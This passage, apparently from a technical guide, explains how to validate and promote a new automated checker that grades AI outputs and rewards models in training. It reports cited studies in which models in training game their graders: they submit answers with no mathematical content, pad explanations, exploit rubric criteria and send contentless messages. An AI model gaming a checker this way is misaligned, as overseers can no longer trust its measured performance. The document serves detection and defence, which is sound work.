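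More complex models allow for correlated mistakes, but their estimates depend on the form of correlation the analyst assumes. The FDA notes that different models can fit the same data equally well yet give very different error rates, and it recommends reporting a range of them. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) argues that one can't tell from agreement between language models whether they reached their verdicts independently.

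A panel of language-model judges runs into the same trouble. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, they carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* were worth 2.2. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues made, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

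A more cautious method is to list every possibility the data allow. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* does this for judges, including cases where their errors are correlated. In the example, after all the splits are settled, this method would show only that the incumbent has anywhere from 20 to 3,460 false accepts. That range is too wide to be useful, but it shows how much of the latent-class model's precision comes from its assumption.

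### Combining a few human labels with many model judgments

A language-model judge can review every split at low cost, and a small set of human labels can then correct its mistakes. One way is to measure the judge's error rates on items that people have labelled and put those rates into the formula used for reviewers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this, treating the human labels as correct, and calculates intervals that include the uncertainty from both the judged and the human-labelled items. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions that the corrected estimates and their intervals can become unstable when the labelled set is small.

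The labelled items also have to resemble the ones the judge will review. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on what it reads, so a team can't in general reuse rates measured on one AI agent for another. Rates measured on ordinary items may not hold for split items either, because split items are a selected group. For example, the earlier judge from the new checker's family passes 3% of ordinary bad items but half of those the new checker wrongly accepted. It would mark 90 of the 540 new-only accepts as bad. Correcting that count with its ordinary error rates gives 68, less than half of the true 140.

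Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's count using human labels on a random sample of the same items, so it doesn't need error rates measured on other data. The judge reviews all 540 new-only accepts, and people review a random 100 of them. Suppose the judge marks 155 of the 540 as bad. In the sample, the judge marks 29 as bad and people mark 26, so the judge overcounts by 3 in 100, or about 16 in 540. Subtracting 16 from 155 gives a corrected estimate of 139.

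If the judge and the reviewers disagree on 11 of the 100 items, the margin of error is about 35, compared with 46 from the human labels alone. The improvement disappears at about 19 disagreements, and with more disagreements than that, the estimate is less precise than one based only on the human labels. The estimate is unbiased in all these cases, as long as the sample is random and the human labels are right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) proposes a latent-class model but acknowledges that methods based on a labelled random sample need fewer assumptions when the goal is a single overall rate.

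## Testing the new checker against a generator that adapts to it

Error rates from a shadow run describe only the items in that run. The generator produced those items while the incumbent was deciding what passed, so they reflect what the incumbent rewards. A model in training has mostly stopped using tricks that fail against the incumbent, and it has not been rewarded for tricks that work only on the new checker. Those tricks start to earn rewards when the new checker takes over.

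Suppose the new checker has a flaw that makes it accept any answer containing a certain meaningless phrase, and the model writes this phrase once in 100,000 answers. A shadow run of 10,000 items has only about a 10% chance of including it. While the old checker decides rewards, the phrase never earns one, so training makes it even rarer. After the switch, it earns a reward every time. If the odds of the model using it double 17 times, it goes from one answer in 100,000 to more than half of them. The shadow run's false-accept rate was right for the answers it sampled, but it is useless once the model's answers have changed this much.

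People also adapt to checkers. Students learn what an automatic grader gives marks for, and attackers look for requests that a safety classifier lets through. This is why Anthropic learned more about attacks from red-teaming than from its shadow run. Adaptation is easier to study in training experiments because researchers can record every attempt.

### A grader that improved on paper and failed in training

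Huang and colleagues tested mathematics graders on a fixed set of answers and then used them to train a model. On the fixed set, the rule-based graders had an average precision of over 99%, meaning that almost every answer they accepted was correct. Their recall averaged the 86% mentioned earlier and ranged from 78% to 95% depending on the rules and the problems. Even on this set, the rules rejected more correct answers when the generators were stronger models.

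For training, they combined Hugging Face's rule-based grader with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters. The language model checked only the answers that the rules had rejected, so an answer passed if either grader accepted it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, which had averaged 41.0 on six mathematics benchmarks. Training with the rules alone raised the average to 55.0. Training with the combined grader raised it to 57.3 but took about a quarter longer.

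Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model on about 20,000 examples of correct grading. On answers that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. To see whether the improvement carried over to training, they had the model in training answer 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and compared the grader's rewards with GPT-4o's verdicts.

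The fine-tuned grader and GPT-4o agreed closely until about iteration 450. The fine-tuned grader's rewards then jumped, while GPT-4o's verdicts on the model's answers became less favorable. The model had learned to submit answers with no mathematical content, which the fine-tuned grader accepted. The model's best checkpoint averaged 55.6, barely better than with the rules alone, and its accuracy later collapsed.

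GPT-4o supplied the labels for fine-tuning this grader and was also the reference that revealed its errors. Any mistakes the two shared would have made the gap look smaller, which makes the result more convincing.

Each iteration used 1,024 problems with eight answers each, so the generator had made about 3.7 million attempts by iteration 450, compared with 8,000 answers in the fixed set. The table compares the graders on problems from the collection used for training. Precision and recall are for the rules and the grading model together, while the attack results are for the grading model alone on six kinds of nonsense or manipulative answers.

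| Model consulted after the rules | Precision | Recall | Attacks accepted | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 93.5% | Not tested | Stable |
| Original 1.5-billion-parameter model | 98.6% | 96.8% | 5–26% | Stable |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 98.3% | 97.3% | 11–35% | Exploited |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 99.2% | 97.7% | 0–1% | Stable |

Fine-tuning changed the combined grader's precision and recall by half a point or less, yet the model in training exploited only the fine-tuned version. A team would not have predicted this from the fixed set. The attack tests were more informative but did not fully predict the outcome either, since the original version accepted up to a quarter of some attacks and still wasn't exploited in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to find those flaws. If so, a stable run with one generator is little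 assurance that a stronger one won't exploit the checker.

xVerify-3B-Ia gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, which leaves an attacker less text to steer. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the reference throughout. Huang and colleagues recommend graders of this kind when a training run needs a model as a checker, though only one such training run supports the advice.

The fine-tuned grader also failed on two other training sets. On a second mathematics collection, its rewards diverged from GPT-4o's at about step 400, and the trained model averaged 55.5 on the benchmarks, compared with 58.7 using the rules alone. On general science questions, the rewards diverged after about 200 steps, and the trained model scored 35.9 on a graduate-level science test, slightly below its 36.4 before training. Fine-tuning doesn't always make a grader fail, since another fine-tuned grader,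 general-verifier, beat the rules on both sets.

### Weak and strong graders for open-ended answers

Many questions in medicine and science have no answer key. For these, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a language model decide which criteria an answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weak or a strong grader while a panel of three stronger models judged the same answers without affecting the reward.

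The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria before training. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects. Every 25 iterations, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. They call this the exploitation rate.

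With the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel found that the model's answers lacked most of what the grader had newly begun to credit. With the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak medical grader in much the same way.

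The problem didn't show in the weak grader's own scores, which kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the score of the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. This measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them in every run. A team could use it between more expensive reviews.

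A stronger grader didn't help with faults in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, panel members preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and training produced longer answers with more false claims. A reference that applies the same rubric as the new checker would miss these faults.

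Each configuration had only one training run, and the panel consists of language models that could make the same mistakes as the graders. But the contrast between the weak and strong graders appeared in both subjects and on a benchmark that neither grader scored.

### An experiment with a computable true score

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request. Each policy is a short program that depends on ten features of the request, such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which features mattered and score each explanation without relying on a model as the reference.

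They then trained the model on flawed versions of this score. One, the sufficiency score, measured only whether the features in the explanation were enough to determine the decision. Unlike the true score, it didn't penalize irrelevant features, so a long enough list would always be sufficient.

After 150 steps, the flawed score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, and in one late example it listed eight features when only three mattered. Models trained on the true score reached 0.838 and 0.905, so the task was learnable.

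This is a small study. The models had about four billion parameters, the main results come from one family of artificial policies, and each final score rests on 96 test cases. The results also support the direction of the harm better than its size, which didn't replicate. In the original setup, models trained on the sufficiency score ended up 0.218 below those trained on the true score. In ten runs with different software, the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, and it exceeded two standard errors in only seven. Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether the size of the trained component, numerical precision or the amount of training explained the difference, and none did.

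A test on real policies gives another reason to choose the reference score carefully. The model that padded its explanations got the highest overall score, 0.779, even though its precision was among the lowest. Real policies are simpler, and an explanation that lists nearly every feature rarely misses a relevant one. A team that looked only at the overall score would have chosen this model.

### Why other studies find errors harmless

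Some researchers have found that training still works when the checker makes many errors. Arunkumar and colleagues report that Plesner and colleagues (2026) found no harm from random errors at rates of up to 15%, and that Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) found random false rejects more damaging than random false accepts in grade-school mathematics. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) cites a theoretical result by Rad and colleagues that training with a noisy checker still produces the right behavior if the checker's recall is higher than its false-accept rate.

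The theoretical result follows from the measure *J* described earlier, which is 1 − *a* − *b* for a false-accept rate *a* and a false-reject rate *b*. If errors are random, a good answer gets an average reward of 1 − *b* and a bad one gets *a*, so *J* is the good answer's advantage (0.92 for the new checker in the 10,000-item example). As long as *J* is positive, random errors slow learning but don't reverse it.

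Now suppose the model discovers a trick that the checker accepts with probability *t*. If an honest attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *s*, it earns *s*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*a* on average. The trick earns more whenever

*s* < (*t* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned grader accepted one kind of attack 35% of the time. With *t* at 35% and the example's error rates, the checker would accept the trick more often than a real attempt on any problem that the model solves less than about 35% of the time. Yet if one in 1,000 bad answers in the shadow run used the trick, it would account for 0.035 percentage points of the 3% false-accept rate.

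The findings are compatible because researchers who add random errors create false accepts that no model can learn to produce, whereas a real checker repeatedly accepts particular kinds of bad answer. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite Egashira and colleagues (2026), who added systematic errors to arithmetic grading. Training was sometimes only delayed and sometimes collapsed, and the overall error rate didn't predict which would happen.

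Random false rejects may do more harm than random false accepts because training usually compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If only one of eight answers is right and the grader rejects it, all eight get zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A random false accept reinforces a wrong answer, but the next one reinforces a different mistake. This explanation would also fit Huang and colleagues' results, in which recovering wrongly rejected answers gained 2.3 points and a false accept that the model could learn to exploit ruined the run.

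The length of the experiment and the ability of the generator matter too. Stopping the experiment at iteration 400 would have revealed nothing wrong with the fine-tuned grader. In one of Arunkumar and colleagues' replications, a model that started at 0.672 lost only 0.017 under the sufficiency score, but the same model lost 0.087 when it had more preparation and started at 0.764.

Error rates from different studies may not measure the same thing. When Arunkumar and colleagues gave each of the ten features a 15% chance of being misread, about 80% of explanations contained at least one error. The true score ended at 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs, and at 0.821 in a run with a 5% chance. In an earlier version without a limit on the size of each training update, the 15% noise reduced the score to 0.083.

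Cai and colleagues propose correcting the reward for known error rates, which improved training in mathematics with both artificial and real errors. A correction that is right on average replaces the reward *r*, which is 1 or 0, with

(*r* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

With the new checker's error rates, the corrected reward is 1.05 for an accepted answer and −0.03 for a rejected one, so good answers earn 1 on average and bad ones 0. Cai and colleagues have a second correction that needs only the false-reject rate, which they estimate during training by having a small language model recheck rejected answers. But a correction based on average rates can't stop an exploit, because a trick that always passes would still earn 1.05.

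A team can therefore rely on the tolerance results only if it has evidence that the checker's false accepts are close to random. Without that evidence, it should look for false accepts that a model could learn to exploit.

### Known-answer items

One way to test the new checker is to introduce a single fault into a correct item and see whether the checker rejects it. The test should also require the checker to accept the original, because otherwise a checker that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

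Abrich did this with the checkers for two benchmarks. In AppWorld, an AI agent uses simulated apps for things like payments and music, and in WorkArena it fills in workplace forms in a browser. Researchers also use both sets of tasks in training. Abrich started from each benchmark's correct solution and left out some of the requested work, changed it, or added something nobody had asked for. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to request money from several coworkers, and in the edited run one of them got the request twice.

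| Fault added to a correct run | AppWorld runs wrongly accepted | WorkArena runs wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | 0 of 168 | 0 of 93 |
| Unrequested change | 6 of 48 | 36 of 36 |

Both checkers were good at confirming that the agent had done the work but poor at detecting when it had also done something else. Abrich wrote the faults after reading the checkers' code, so the counts don't estimate how often the checkers fail in normal use.

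The result had to be checked independently. AppWorld's checker accepted 39 runs in which Abrich had repeated an action, but in 33 of them the repeat made no additional recorded change, so there was no proof of harm. WorkArena's checker accepted nine forms with a field left out, and was right each time because the field's default value was already correct.

In AppWorld, the repaired tests count the new records. They rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. They also passed 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had accepted, which suggests the repair wasn't too strict.

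Abrich didn't train a model, so nobody knows whether a model in training would find these gaps. The duplicate earns the same reward as the correct run, so training wouldn't push a model to produce it, but also wouldn't correct a model that already does. This makes the duplicate less dangerous than a trick that lets a model skip the work.

A team replacing a checker could adapt the method as follows:

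1. Take an item known to be correct and confirm that the new checker accepts it.
2. Choose the faults before looking at any verdicts, and introduce one at a time. Include missing work, wrong values, unrequested extras and padding.
3. Confirm without either checker that the edited item is now wrong.
4. Run the new checker on both versions exactly as it will run in production. WorkArena's checker caught some of the unrequested changes when it ran after every step, but none when it ran only once at the end.
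5. If it misses a fault, repair it and rerun every pair, along with correct solutions that look quite different from the original.
6. Keep some pairs away from the people making repairs, so that the final score isn't just a record of what they fixed.

Abrich's method assumes a checker whose verdicts don't vary between runs, so a language-model judge needs several runs per item. If the judge accepts a faulty item 10% of the time, there is only a 41% chance that at least one of five runs will accept it.

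Edits that leave an item correct are also useful, because they test for false rejects. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for agents that use phone apps. Its checker compares an agent's actions with a correct sequence, using exact rules for things like email addresses and a language model for the wording of messages. Froger and colleagues edited correct sequences, keeping some correct and making others incorrect, and tested whether the checker accepted the first group and rejected the second.

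Froger and colleagues acknowledge that such tests catch only behavior that someone anticipated, and that the edited sequences may not resemble what real agents do. So they also compared the checker with human labels on 450 real runs, where it agreed 98% of the time. A language model with the same criteria in its prompt agreed only 72% of the time and accepted too much. When they trained an agent with an early version of their checker, the agent learned to send messages with no useful content that the language model still accepted. They added a general check on style and saw no further exploitation in later experiments.

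If the checker gives scores instead of verdicts, the team can test whether it ranks known items correctly. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality and counted how often each checker scored the worse of two higher. The sufficiency score did so 21% of the time. A language-model judge ranked only 9% of pairs wrongly on policies from the training set, though it looked risky because its scores were above the true score early in training. Training with the judge ended at 0.865, about the same as training on the true score. This single run suggests that scoring everything too high is less of a problem than scoring the wrong items too high.

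Proof checkers allow an even simpler test, called a canary, which is a false theorem placed among the problems that a generator receives. It has no valid proof, so if the checker accepts a proof of it, the team knows something is broken without reading the proof. The team should choose statements whose negations it can prove, to be certain they are false. Impossible tasks serve the same purpose in programming, and Abrich cites ImpossibleBench (2025), which measures how often models exploit the tests on such tasks.

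Canaries also work during training. If 1% of the 8,192 answers in each iteration (about 82) were for canaries, a trick that appeared in 5% of answers would show up on at least one canary in over 98% of iterations. The team should leave canaries out of the training update, because a reward for "solving" one would teach the model to cheat.

### A limited trial run

Known-answer items test for faults that people think of. To find others, the team can let the new checker give the reward for a limited time and watch what the generator learns:

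1. Make a copy of the generator to train in isolation. Nobody should use its outputs or release the trained copy.
2. Let only the new checker determine the reward. The incumbent judges the same answers, but its verdicts are only recorded.
3. Set aside 1,000 questions that the model doesn't train on. Every 25 iterations, have it answer them, and record the verdicts of both checkers and a stronger reference.
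4. Stop if the new checker's verdicts move too far from the reference's, or if the reference's score starts to fall while the new checker's rises.
5. Have people examine the answers that only the new checker accepted, looking for a common pattern.

The old checker is useful because it usually takes little enough compute to run on every answer. A sudden rise in answers that only the new checker accepts is a reason to investigate early, but it doesn't prove a fault, because the new checker may have been introduced to accept good answers that the old one rejects. The stopping rule should therefore depend on the reference.

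Counting the answers that the new checker accepts and the reference rejects reveals false accepts that a comparison of acceptance rates can hide, because false rejects offset them. In the 10,000-item example, the new checker accepts 180 bad items and rejects 200 good ones. It therefore accepts 3,980 items, and its acceptance rate is only 0.2 percentage points below the reference's, which accepts the 4,000 good items.

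Neither Huang and colleagues nor Mahmoud and colleagues set a numerical limit for the gap, so a team has to choose its own. Suppose the reference is always right and the new checker starts with the example's 18 false accepts per 1,000 answers. The team could stop the trial if the count goes above 35. If nothing has changed, the count would pass that limit by chance at about one checkpoint in 10,000. If an exploit appears in another 3% of answers, the count would pass it at any single checkpoint about 97% of the time. A real reference makes mistakes, so the team should measure the starting count instead of assuming it.

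The trial should be as long as the planned training and use a generator at least as capable as the one to be trained. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned grader broke down after about 450, 400 and 200 steps on three training sets, so a trial of 300 steps would have caught only one failure. Long trials are expensive, as each of their runs took 32 high-end processors about three days. Using the reference to check 1,000 answers every 25 iterations adds little to this, since 450 iterations would take 18,000 verdicts, about 0.5% of the number of rewards.

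When an exploit stops a trial, the team should turn it into new known-answer items, repair the checker and restart from a copy of the generator saved before the exploit appeared. Continuing with the later copy would test the repair on a model that has already learned to focus on one weakness. The new trial has to run to its full length, because the model may learn to exploit another weakness once the first is fixed.

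A trick that fools both the new checker and the reference produces no measurable gap between their results, just as the false Collatz proof got past two kernels. People should therefore also review a random sample of the answers that passed every check, without using the new checker's rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, a reviewer who compared the trained model's answers with the original model's would have noticed that the trained model's were longer and less accurate, even though both the grader and the panel gave them higher rubric scores.

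## Promoting the new checker and retiring the old one

Settled splits, known-answer items and a trial run all give evidence about the new checker, but a team still has to decide how much is enough, and it should write down the criteria before the shadow run starts. By the time the results arrive, the engineers have put months into the new checker and may be tempted to choose a limit that it just passes.

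### Five stages

The decision is easier in stages, because each one gives the new checker a little more power and the team can reverse it.

| Stage | Enter when | Evidence to collect | Step back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow | Running the incumbent against itself gives no unexplained splits | Split verdicts, settled by tests or reviewers | Either checker changes (start a new count) |
| 2. Both must accept | The team has settled the splits and can afford more false rejects | Complaints about rejected items; new-only accepts, still logged | False rejects or retries exceed their limit |
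| 3. New checker decides, new-only accepts escalated | The new checker passes its known-answer items, and reviewers are accurate enough | Share of bad items among those escalated, by category | The review queue overflows, or that share rises |
| 4. New checker decides, incumbent sampled | The new checker meets all four criteria below | The incumbent's verdicts on a random sample | Reviewers confirm a false accept in a high-cost category, or sampled new-only accepts rise |
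| 5. Retirement | Stage 4 has run for a set period without trouble, and tests cover every fault that only the incumbent caught | Results on a retained test set; random reviews | A test fails (restore the archived incumbent) |

The riskiest move is from stage 3 to stage 4. Until then, nothing that the incumbent rejects can pass without a reviewer's approval. In the 10,000-item example, 40 bad items get through in stage 3 if reviewers make no mistakes. In stage 4, the same checker would let through 180. Four criteria should therefore guard stage 4:

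- The false-accept rate is below a fixed ceiling in every category. The ceiling applies to the upper end of the confidence interval, so a small sample can't pass by luck.
- There are no unexplained new-only accepts in categories where a false accept is very costly. An explanation includes the correct verdict and the reason the checkers disagreed.
- The new checker passes the known-answer items, including some that its developers have never seen.
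- A trial run has reached its full length without the generator learning an exploit.

The trial matters most when the checker's verdicts are used to reward a model in training. In stage 3, the escalated items would stay out of the training update, so the trial is the only time before stage 4 when the model can be rewarded for something the old checker rejects.

Rolling back the promotion protects only future items, so the team should also rerun the old checker on everything the new one has accepted since the last clean result, and have someone review the items on which the two disagree.

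### Updates to the new checker

A repair or a model update can change the new checker enough to invalidate earlier results. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes among language models that grade essays. All five changed how severely the model graded, and none kept the agreement score within the bounds set in advance for equivalence. With Anthropic's Sonnet models, agreement rose from version 4 to 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6.

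*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, suggests measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)],

where *g*ₜ(*x*) is version *t*'s outcome for request *x*. A change may be an improvement, so *D* only identifies the items that someone should inspect.

For judges that give scores, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* proposes a test of about 200 calls on items of known quality. It asks three questions in order:

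1. Can the judge still tell items apart? If more than half of its scores are the same number, or it barely separates sound items from flawed ones, the team should not deploy it.
2. Has the ranking of items changed by more than it does when either version is simply run twice? If so, the team should rescore old items or keep the old judge.
3. Has only the overall level moved, with more than 10% of items crossing the pass mark? If so, the team can recalibrate the scores.

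Asking the first question exposed a serious failure. After an update from version 3.1 to 3.2, Mistral-Small gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score. It still wrote specific reasons for each proposal, so an engineer reading the explanations would have noticed nothing wrong.

The thresholds are provisional because the researchers settled them after seeing much of their data. The test then gave a plausible diagnosis for two further updates. But for the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, only 12.5% of the 48 test items crossed the pass mark, compared with 33% in the larger pool, so a short test can detect a change without showing how large it is.

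### A log of changes kept and undone

Rosset and colleagues published a log of an AI agent's revisions to their web-task verifier. The agent started from the human expert's best version and tried to raise kappa, the chance-corrected agreement with human labels. It had to undo any change that raised the false-accept rate.

| Run | Change | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Baseline |
| 1 | Fixes to the outcome check | Undone: false-accept rate for process 8.82% |
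| 2 | More precise criteria, more tolerance of trivial faults | Kept |
| 3 | Rules about product variants, worked examples and when to stop before a purchase | Undone: 5.88% |
| 4 | The same aim by another route | Undone: 5.88% |
| 5 | Matching against worked examples | Undone: two false accepts for outcome |
| 6 | Rubric score shown to the outcome check | Kept |
| 7 | Four new rules, including one for superlatives such as "cheapest" | Undone: kappa fell |
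| 8 | Run 7 without the superlative rule | Undone: kappa fell |
| 9 | None | Kappa 0.6407: run 6 had been lucky |
| 10 | Same as run 8 | Kept |
| 11 | Consistency rules and a required check of named rules | Kept |

Run 9 was the most useful because it reused the same prompts and showed how much kappa varied between runs. Identical prompts gave kappas from 0.64 to 0.71, so some of run 6's apparent gain was noise. The agent had compared runs 7 and 8 with run 6's inflated kappa and undone the changes from both. With a more realistic baseline, it tried run 8's changes again in run 10 and kept them. Run 10's result could also have been luck. Across three runs of the verifier, kappa had a standard deviation of 0.03, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.04. Averaging five runs of each version would reduce that to about 0.02.

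The false-accept figures are also noisy. The percentages for process correspond to two and three mistakes on 34 failed tasks. If the verifier's true rate were one in 34, it would still make two or more mistakes about 26% of the time, and the agent would undo a harmless change. If a change tripled that rate, the verifier would still make at most one mistake about 19% of the time, and the agent would keep the harmful change. The rule was sensible, but the test set was too small to apply it reliably.

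The expert and the agent also tuned the verifier on the same 140 tasks. It wrongly accepted 1% of failed outcomes on those tasks, compared with 8% on the 106 tasks labelled by Browserbase's annotators. Different tasks and annotators could explain some of the gap, but the gap is still a good reason to test each new checker on fresh items before promoting it.

### How small losses add up

A team may allow each new checker to be slightly worse than the last in exchange for some other benefit. If the team lets the false-accept rate rise by half a percentage point each time, four replacements could take it from 1% to 3%, the new checker's rate in the 10,000-item example. Each replacement would pass its comparison with the previous checker, even if the team would have refused the full rise in one step.

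Medical researchers call the same problem bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by no more than a margin set in advance. In *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) describe how a slightly inferior treatment can become the standard for the next trial. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original. According to *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, coronary stents and implanted valves carry this risk when researchers compare each generation only with the one before.

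In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the problem for diagnostic software. An update was acceptable if it improved either sensitivity or specificity and lowered the other by no more than five points. In the first simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Any two updates in a row therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In the second simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better.

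The table gives the final sensitivity, which was almost the same as the final specificity in every case.

| Approval rule | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Compare with every approved version | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Comparing only with the last approved version let performance decline steadily. Comparing only with the first version prevented this, but when the first version was weak, later gains could be lost. Comparing with every approved version worked well in both cases, though it adopted large improvements somewhat more slowly. In a third simulation, its average sensitivity was 0.753, against 0.771 for comparing only with the last version. These results assume a stable patient population. *Learning how to approve updates to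 machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that the usual statistical guarantees for repeated approvals fail when the data change over time, as they do when a generator adapts.

Drug trials also show how a comparison can miss that the new option is worse. If 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to as much as 8–10%, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*. Using the old checker's verdict whenever the new one times out has a similar effect, because it makes the two checkers look more alike than they are.

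A new treatment will appear no worse than the old one if the trial is too insensitive to detect a difference. *Through the looking glass* reports that the European regulator therefore recommends including a placebo group where possible. Giving patients a placebo is often unethical, but a checker team can run a deliberately weakened copy of the new checker through the same evaluation. If the weakened copy passes, the evaluation can't support a claim that the new checker is no worse than the old one.

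### A fixed limit and a retained test set

An absolute limit on the false-accept rate keeps small losses from accumulating across replacements. With a ceiling of 2%, the third replacement fails at 2.5%, however close it is to its predecessor. The limit should be based on the harm that false accepts cause, because a limit set relative to the current checker changes with each replacement. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, similarly recommends basing the margin partly on the standard drug's original placebo-controlled trials. Regulators typically aim to preserve at least half of the standard drug's effect, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. If four drugs in a row each kept half of their predecessor's effect, the last would have only about 6% of the original effect.

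A ceiling alone would still let the rate drift from 1% to 2%. To prevent that, the team can run every approved version on the same retained set of items with known verdicts and compare the new checker with the best version. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* similarly avoids bio-creep by testing all the candidate treatment lengths in the same trial.

A retained set becomes less reliable as developers learn from its results. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) limits this by telling developers only whether each version passed. Because each new version can depend on the earlier results, four rounds have 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible tests. The simplest correction divides the allowed 5% risk of a wrong approval by 15, so each test can carry a risk of only about 0.33%. The paper also develops less strict methods, which pass an approved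 version's share of the risk on to later tests.

*RADE* recommends testing each update on a persistent set, to compare versions, and on a fresh set, to check whether the results still hold for current items. A team should add newly confirmed false accepts to the tests but score the original items separately, so that rates stay comparable over time.

### Keeping the incumbent or dropping it

The old checker costs money to run, and in stage 3 every new-only accept also takes a reviewer's time. Its rules go out of date, and some of its faults may be impossible to repair, as with Rust's old borrow checker. If it keeps a veto, it will still reject the good work that the team adopted the new checker to accept.

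How much outdated rules matter depends on what the checker is for. Arunkumar and colleagues trained models with a checker that lacked one rule of the access policy. It gave the wrong decision for 10.1% of all possible requests, yet the trained models reached true scores of 0.875 and 0.840, compared with 0.838 and 0.905 with the exact checker. The outdated checker still ranked most explanations correctly, and this kind of training depends mainly on rankings. If the same checker controlled access to a system, it would give the wrong answer for about one in ten possible requests.

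Arunkumar and colleagues also found that, for the same amount of ranking error, checkers that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as ones that underrated them, and they advise leaning towards strictness. The 95% interval for this ratio runs from 1.7 to 7.3, and in a second set of experiments it ran from 1.0 to 10.5, so the evidence that overrating does more damage is stronger than the evidence for how much more. The finding still supports keeping a strict old checker available until a more lenient replacement has proved reliable.

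Retiring the old checker removes a check that may catch what the new one misses, just as nanoda would have caught the false Collatz proof. It also removes the easiest way to notice a change. Rust's developers now want to compare versions of their borrow checker again and have to rebuild the machinery for doing so. Java retired its old verifier only partly, keeping it for files below a certain version number.

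Another compromise is to keep running the old checker on a random sample of items, as a monitor with no power over verdicts. Suppose a service handles a million items a day and samples 1% of them. At the example's rates, the sample would contain about 540 items a day that only the new checker accepts, with a standard deviation of 23. If the generator learned an exploit and used it in 1% of items, that number would rise by about 100, which is easy to see. An exploit in 0.1% of items would add only 10, too few to distinguish from normal daily variation. Counting each category separately makes small exploits easier to find, as does sampling only items that the new checker accepts.

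The monitor works only while the incumbent rejects the exploit, and nothing now discourages the generator from using tricks that fool the incumbent. The team should therefore keep testing the incumbent with known-answer items. It also has to save everything needed to run the incumbent, including libraries and settings. If another company hosts the incumbent model, that company may withdraw it, so the team should store the model's verdicts on the retained set while it can.

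Once the sampled splits stop revealing faults that the other tests miss, the monitor is no longer worth running. If the team still wants a second opinion, a newer checker built on different evidence would probably be more useful than an old one with outdated rules.

### A decision on the 10,000-item example

Suppose the checkers grade answers to science and medical questions. The team has settled all 600 splits and reviewed a sample of 300 items that both checkers accept, with the results given earlier. It set these criteria before the shadow run:

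| Criterion for stage 4 | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
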